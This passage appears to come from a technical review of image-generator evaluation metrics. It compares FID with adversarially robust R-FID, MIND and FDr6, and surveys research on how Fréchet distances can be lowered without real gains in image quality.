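The strangest result is the R-FID of 113.8 between real faces and untruncated StyleGAN2 faces, which have an FID of only 2.65. R-FID isn't large for every pair of sets, since two halves of the real set have an R-FID of 0.006. Generated sets are also close to one another, with an R-FID of 0.46 between α = 0.9 and α = 1.0, and 9.9 between α = 0.7 and α = 1.0.

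Alfarra and colleagues concluded that R-FID is better than FID at telling generated images from real ones, and that StyleGAN2's faces are much further from real faces than they look. But an encoder could separate the two sets perfectly by a detail no viewer would notice or care about, so telling real from fake isn't the same as judging quality. On ImageNet, StyleGAN2's R-FID of 113.8 would fall between the scores for the heaviest blur and for noise of σ = 0.3. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but StyleGAN2's faces don't look nearly that bad.

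The detail could be a slight but consistent difference in colour or sharpness, or it could come from the experiment, for example if the real and generated images were resized differently. Either would put all the generated sets close together and far from the real one, as in the results. The authors didn't run a study with human raters, which could have shown whether people see a difference of this size. The detail is unlikely to be a very faint pixel pattern, since even an optimised change of 0.01 per pixel moved R-FID by only 4.5 on ImageNet.

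### Whether robust encoders agree better with people

Better evidence on human perception came three years later. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested whether adversarial training brings an encoder's similarity measurements closer to human judgments. They used two datasets in which people had seen a reference image and two alternatives, and had picked the alternative that looked more like the reference. An encoder matches a person's choice if it places the same alternative closer to the reference.

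One collection, NIGHTS, has detailed synthetic images that differ in such things as pose, colour and the number of objects. The other, BAPPS, has small patches of photographs with various distortions. The encoders were versions of CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. Croce and colleagues trained the finished encoders further on attacked ImageNet pictures, in which each pixel value could change by up to four brightness steps. They used two training methods: FARE, which directly penalises any movement of an attacked image's features away from the original ones, and TeCoA, which uses the class labels, as Alfarra and colleagues did.

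| Encoder | NIGHTS | BAPPS | NIGHTS under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ConvNeXt-B), original | 87.2% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| CLIP, trained with FARE | 90.6% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| CLIP, trained with TeCoA | 92.3% | 74.1% | 81.9% |
| DINO (ViT-B/16), original | 90.2% | 71.5% | 1.1% |
| DINO, trained with FARE | 90.9% | 74.4% | 72.2% |

Agreement on clean images improved for every encoder in the comparison, by roughly 3 to 8 percentage points for the CLIP models and less for DINO. This is surprising because adversarial training usually makes a network worse on clean images, and it did lower the accuracy of these CLIP models as classifiers. Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses features that mean nothing to people. They also cite findings that robust networks rely more on shape and less on texture, as people do. Karras and colleagues suspected that reliance on texture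 caused FID's blind spots.

They also started from a plain grey image and changed it until its features matched those of a chosen photograph. The result was noise with ordinary CLIP but a recognisable version of the photograph's content with robust CLIP, so a more patient attacker might struggle to get a good R-FID from noise.

They tested their attacks more thoroughly than Alfarra and colleagues did in 2022. Running the attack for more steps hardly lowered the robust encoders' accuracy, an attack that uses no gradients did no better, and large enough perturbations reduced accuracy to zero, so the robustness wasn't just a failure of the attack. The only comparable check Alfarra and colleagues reported for R-FID was that it keeps rising as the allowed perturbation grows.

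The advantage on clean images mostly disappears once an encoder is trained directly on human choices. After such training on NIGHTS, ordinary CLIP agreed with people 95.4% of the time and the robust versions 95.3% and 95.0%. In the earlier *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) adversarially trained a standard measure of similarity between two images and found that it agreed slightly better with people on some distortions. But it reached only 71.6% on NIGHTS in the tests by Croce and colleagues. It uses AlexNet, a much older network, so adversarial training may not be the reason for the low score.

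These results make the idea behind R-FID more plausible, but they concern pairs of images. R-FID compares the means and covariances of whole sets, and an encoder that ranks two alternatives correctly could still exaggerate a small difference shared by every image in a set. Croce and colleagues also did not test the robust Inception network, so its agreement with human judgments remains unmeasured.

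A better encoder also can't restore information that is lost in the formula. Chen, who doesn't test R-FID, notes that it still reduces each set to a mean and a covariance. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only the encoder, and recommend similar work on the distance.

### Use by other researchers

R-FID has not caught on widely. An undated listing on a research portal shows five citations for the paper by Alfarra and colleagues in Scopus, a database of academic publications, though such counts miss many preprints. The team released its code and both networks, so lack of access doesn't explain R-FID's limited use.

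*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) presents PCG, a method that explains a classifier's decisions by showing how an image would have to change for the decision to change. Instead of a meaningful change, such as turning a cat into a dog, such a method may find an adversarial perturbation. Zaher and colleagues used both FID and R-FID to compare PCG with four other methods on StyleGAN2 pictures of animals.

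| Method | FID | R-FID | FID relative to PCG | R-FID relative to PCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCG | 8.3 | 9.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| RSGD-C | 12.7 | 28.3 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| RSGD | 12.9 | 37.8 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| VSGD | 23.5 | 46.7 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| REVISE | 18.5 | 50.1 | 2.2 | 5.5 |

Zaher and colleagues take the wider gaps under R-FID as a sign that part of the other methods' FID comes from changes that only fool the network. The raw gaps aren't enough to establish this because the scales differ, but the ratios in the last two columns, which don't depend on scale, widen too. REVISE also falls to last place under R-FID, and the researchers judged all of its printed examples to be adversarial.

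The comparison may favour PCG, which chooses its changes using the features of another adversarially trained network. R-FID's encoder is a separate network, but the two are likely to respond to images in similar ways.

PCG's images come from StyleGAN2, but their R-FID to real animal photographs is only 9.1, compared with 113.8 for StyleGAN2's faces. If Zaher and colleagues used the released networks in the same way, a robust Inception network doesn't always place StyleGAN2's images far from real ones. Much of the distance for the faces would then be due to the faces themselves or to how Alfarra and colleagues prepared them.

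## How a generator's score can improve without better images

In an appendix, Alfarra and colleagues warned that GAN designers could improve their scores by adding imperceptible perturbations to generated images or latent codes. Their experiments didn't test this, because the small changes they made worsened the scores, and only noise images scored better. Other researchers have since found several ways to lower FID far more than the images improve, some of which can happen without any intent to cheat.

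The simplest way is to switch software, which affects FID as it does the Inception Score. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) scored the same StyleGAN2 face generator with two versions of the Inception network. The FID was 5.30 with the TensorFlow version and 30% lower, at 3.69, with the PyTorch version. Researchers who copy a rival's FID from another paper and compute their own with different software can gain or lose that much without noticing. They can avoid this by scoring every generator with the same code, but the methods below can improve a score even then.

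### Choosing which images to score

To find which parts of an image influence FID most, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues added one generated image to 49,999 others and used gradients to trace its effect on the score back to regions of the picture. In pictures of people, the most influential regions were mostly outside the face. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, so the network assigns these pictures to classes such as "seat belt", "bow tie" and "mortarboard", and the influential regions were where those objects would be. To get a very low FID, a face generator has to produce such objects about as often as they occur in the real photographs.

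The researchers tried two ways to lower FID without changing the generator. In the first, they counted how many of 50,000 real faces the Inception network put in each class, then generated faces and discarded any whose class was already full, until the counts in every class matched. The second method was more powerful. They generated 250,000 faces, used gradient descent to find the weights for these faces that minimised FID, and drew 50,000 of them with those weights as probabilities.

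The table gives the Fréchet distance to real faces, computed with four encoders. ResNet-50 is another ImageNet classifier, SwAV learned from images without class labels, and CLIP learned from captions. Only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Encoder | Random faces | Faces with matching classes | Faces drawn by optimised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (FID) | 5.30 | 4.70 | 1.78 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.11 | 5.59 | 3.85 |
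| SwAV | 1.42 | 1.41 | 1.24 |
| CLIP | 2.76 | 2.74 | 2.64 |

The researchers could not see an improvement in the images despite a 66% fall in FID, which would normally count as a breakthrough and should be visible to anyone. Flawed faces were about as common among the tenth of images with the largest weights as among the tenth with the smallest.

Part of the gain could be genuine, since a set with the right number of mortarboards does resemble the real set more closely. But a large improvement should also show up in CLIP's features, where the distance fell by less than 1% with the first method and about 4% with the second. CLIP's distance does respond to image quality, since in another comparison it differed by about 40% between two generators of visibly different quality.

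The ResNet-50 distance fell by 37%, even though the researchers chose the faces using only Inception. A second encoder is therefore a poor check if it was trained on the same task as the first. R-FID may have this weakness too, because its network was also trained to predict ImageNet classes.

The same thing can happen by accident. Projected FastGAN is a generator whose discriminator uses features from a network already trained on ImageNet, so it may learn to reproduce the details that improve FID. In a 2021 study, Axel Sauer and colleagues found that people rated its faces below StyleGAN2's, even though its FID was much better. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues then compared versions of the two generators with similar FID and recall, the measure of variety. Projected FastGAN's faces had many more distortions and a much worse CLIP distance. This case matters most in practice because nobody had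 tried to manipulate the score, and human raters confirmed that it was misleading.

### Matching the mean and covariance

While those methods exploit the encoder, others exploit the formula, which uses only the mean and covariance. Suppose that a feature follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in real images, but is −1 in half of the generated images and 1 in the other half. The mean and variance are the same, so the Fréchet distance is 0, even though no generated image has a value near 0, where real images are most common.

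Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, extended this idea to any number of features. Let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of the real features. Let $u_i$ be the independent directions in which they vary, $\lambda_i$ the variance along each direction, and $T$ the total variance. For each direction, place two points on opposite sides of the mean:

$$v_i^{\pm} = \mu \pm \sqrt{T}\,u_i, \qquad \text{each with probability } \frac{\lambda_i}{2T}$$

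The two points in each pair average to μ, so the overall mean is μ. The variance along $u_i$ is the pair's probability, $\lambda_i/T$, times the squared distance from the mean, $T$, which gives $\lambda_i$. For example, with two features of variance 3 and 1, every point is 2 from the mean, and the first pair has three quarters of the probability. For the 2,048 Inception features, 4,096 points are enough to reach an FID of exactly 0.

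Berthet and colleagues then took 4,096 copies of a single image and altered each copy to bring its features close to one of these points. The changes were so small that the researchers had to magnify them a hundredfold to show them in print. FID fell to 11.2% of its starting value.

Imperceptible changes can therefore lower FID, as Alfarra and colleagues had warned. But the experiment used a set of identical images, which has no variety and so leaves a lot of room for improvement. A competitive generator already comes close to the right mean and covariance, and the experiment doesn't show how much further such changes could lower its score.

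As a remedy, Berthet and colleagues proposed the Monge Inception Distance (MIND). It projects every image's features onto a random direction in feature space, which leaves one number per image. It sorts the numbers for the real and generated sets separately, pairs them by rank, and averages the squared differences. It then averages the results over up to 1,000 directions and multiplies by about 6,000 to make the values close to those of FID. In the example with −1 and 1, MIND pairs every negative value with −1 and every positive value with 1. The average squared difference is about 0.40, whereas the Fréchet distance is 0.

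MIND also needs only about 5,000 images instead of 50,000. But under the same attack it fell to 31.1% of its starting value. This is partly because MIND also depends on the mean and covariance of the image features, so it falls when the generated images' values get closer to the real ones. Another likely reason is that a random direction combines 2,048 features, and the distributions of such combinations tend to look like bell curves even when the original distributions differ.

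A better formula also can't make up for a poor encoder, and Berthet and colleagues used Inception features in their experiments. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had already tested a kernel measure on their selected faces. Like MIND, it reflects the whole distribution of features and not just the mean and covariance. Its value fell by 88%, so it was no more robust to this selection than FID.

### Training a generator to lower FID

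A developer can also train a generator to minimise FID, but a reliable FID needs tens of thousands of images, too many to compute gradients for at every training step. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, avoided this problem by keeping running averages of the mean and covariance over many batches and computing gradients only for the current batch of 1,024 images.

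They used this method to give finished generators a last round of training. One was pMF, which isn't a GAN but also turns random noise into an image in a single step. The FID of its largest version fell from 2.29 to 0.72.

The 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which are separate from the training photographs, have an FID of 1.68 against the training set, which is worse than the generator's score. A sample of real photographs never has exactly the same mean and covariance as the training set, whereas Yang and colleagues trained the generator to reproduce those statistics. An FID below 1.68 therefore doesn't mean that images are more realistic than photographs.

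Human raters confirmed this. Seventeen people cast 2,929 votes on pairs of grids, each with nine images of the same class, and chose the grid that looked more realistic. They preferred real photographs to the best generator in the study, a version of pMF that Yang and colleagues had trained on three encoders, with an FID of 0.77. (The study didn't include the version with an FID of 0.72.) But the raters also preferred the retrained generators to the originals in all three families tested, so the images had improved, though by less than the FID scores suggest.

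Yang and colleagues proposed a broader measure, FDr6. For each of six encoders, they divide the Fréchet distance of the generated images by that of the validation photographs, and then average the six ratios:

$$\mathrm{FDr}^6 = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\frac{\mathrm{FD}_i(\text{generated},\ \text{training})}{\mathrm{FD}_i(\text{validation},\ \text{training})}$$

Real validation photographs score exactly 1, and lower is better. The division also puts all the encoders on a common scale, which Alfarra and colleagues lacked when they compared FID with R-FID. These are the ratios for the version of pMF with an FID of 0.72:

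| Inception | ConvNeXt | MAE | DINOv2 | CLIP | SigLIP2 | Average (FDr6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 0.62 | 3.42 | 3.58 | 10.27 | 10.81 | 4.86 |

The generated images are closer to the training set than real photographs are when measured with Inception and ConvNeXt, but several times further away with the other four encoders. CLIP and SigLIP2 contribute 72% of the average, FDr6. Both were trained on images paired with text, so for this generator FDr6 mostly reflects one kind of encoder.

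FID and FDr6 often move in opposite directions, as these versions of the smallest pMF show:

| Version | FID | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Trained on Inception features | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| The same, with outdated statistics | 1.22 | 17.67 |
| Trained on Inception-based scores, 100 times the usual learning rate | 2.09 | 50.66 |
| Trained on SigLIP2 features | 7.71 | 5.85 |

In the third row, Yang and colleagues computed the mean and covariance from the last 500,000 images, many of which came from earlier stages of training. FID was still better than the original's, but FDr6 was worse. The fourth row, a deliberate stress test, produced an Inception Score of 660, against 232 for real photographs, and a better FID than the original, but the images had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours. The last row shows the opposite error, with FID more than doubling even though the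 researchers judged that objects in these images were better formed than in the version with the lowest FID.

### Fréchet hacking

In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues call this problem "Fréchet hacking". The distance that a generator is trained on keeps falling, while image quality and the distances measured with other encoders stall or get worse. Their clearest example doesn't involve training the generator. They computed a single noise pattern that would lower the FID of the original version of the smallest pMF, then added it to every image. FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56, even though the noise was clearly visible.

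Gao and colleagues' experiment comes closer than the others to what Alfarra and colleagues warned about, because it improves a working generator's score by altering its finished images. The remaining difference is that people can see the noise. But Gao and colleagues used one noise pattern for all images, while the 2022 attacks computed a separate change for each image and had enormous effects on FID with changes too small to see. An invisible version of this attack that tailored the noise to each image would probably work too.

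Gao and colleagues also followed another generator, JiT-B, while training it on Inception features. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, its distance fell by 29.4% when measured with Inception but rose by 8.5% when measured with CLIP, so a developer who watched only FID would have continued training.

As a remedy, the researchers train an extra encoder alongside the generator. The encoder learns to maximize the Fréchet distance between real and generated images, and the generator learns to reduce it. Because the encoder keeps changing, the generator can't keep exploiting the same weakness in it. The encoder could increase the distance just by multiplying all its features by a large number, so the researchers rescale the features to give the real images a fixed spread.

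This improved results with encoders that weren't used in training. But it doesn't provide a new way to compare models, because each generator trains against a different encoder and the resulting distances aren't comparable.

### Comparing generators in 2026

Researchers still routinely report FID in 2026, but on ImageNet it no longer separates the best generators well. The latent version of Drift-L has an FID of 1.53 and REG, another generator, has 1.54, both lower than the 1.68 for real photographs, yet their FDr6 scores are 10.92 and 4.64. Neither was trained directly on Fréchet distances in the way described above, so FID can fail to distinguish good generators even when nobody optimises it.

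Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still considered FID useful for detecting failed training, following a training run, and comparing settings of the same model. They based the last judgment partly on conversations with people who had trained more than 10,000 generators. They trusted FID less for comparing generators that differ in design or training method, and recommended checking any improvement with an encoder that hadn't learned ImageNet's classes. The JiT-B run adds an exception to this 2022 advice, since it shows that FID can be unreliable even within a single training run if the generator is trained to optimize it.

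Which encoders to use for the check depends on how the developers trained the generator. Yang and colleagues trained many of their models on SigLIP2, Inception and MAE, which make up half of FDr6. Gao and colleagues therefore also averaged the ratios over only the other three encoders. This can reverse a ranking:

| Generator | FID | FDr6 | Average over the three unused encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
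| JiT-L, trained on SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.77 | 3.24 | 5.46 |
| BAR-L, without this training | 1.01 | 3.57 | 3.35 |

JiT-L does better on FID and FDr6, but BAR-L is well ahead when measured with the three encoders that JiT-L's training didn't use. The last column is therefore the fairer comparison. It would stop being fair if developers also trained on those encoders, which is likely to happen with any measure that becomes standard.

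Using several encoders makes manipulation harder, since an image must have suitable features in all of them. But FDr6 still reduces each set to a mean and a covariance, so it shares that weakness with FID. Researchers could address both problems by computing MIND with several encoders, since Berthet and colleagues designed it to work with any encoder.

Yang and colleagues ran their human study because they worried that FDr6 might just be a broader measure that developers could still exploit. Human judgement is the best check on whether images look better because it doesn't depend on the choice of encoder or formula. It is a much weaker check on variety. The raters saw nine images at a time and judged only their realism, so a generator that produced the same few excellent pictures of each class could do very well. A human comparison therefore needs a separate measure of variety, such as recall,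 which again depends on an encoder.
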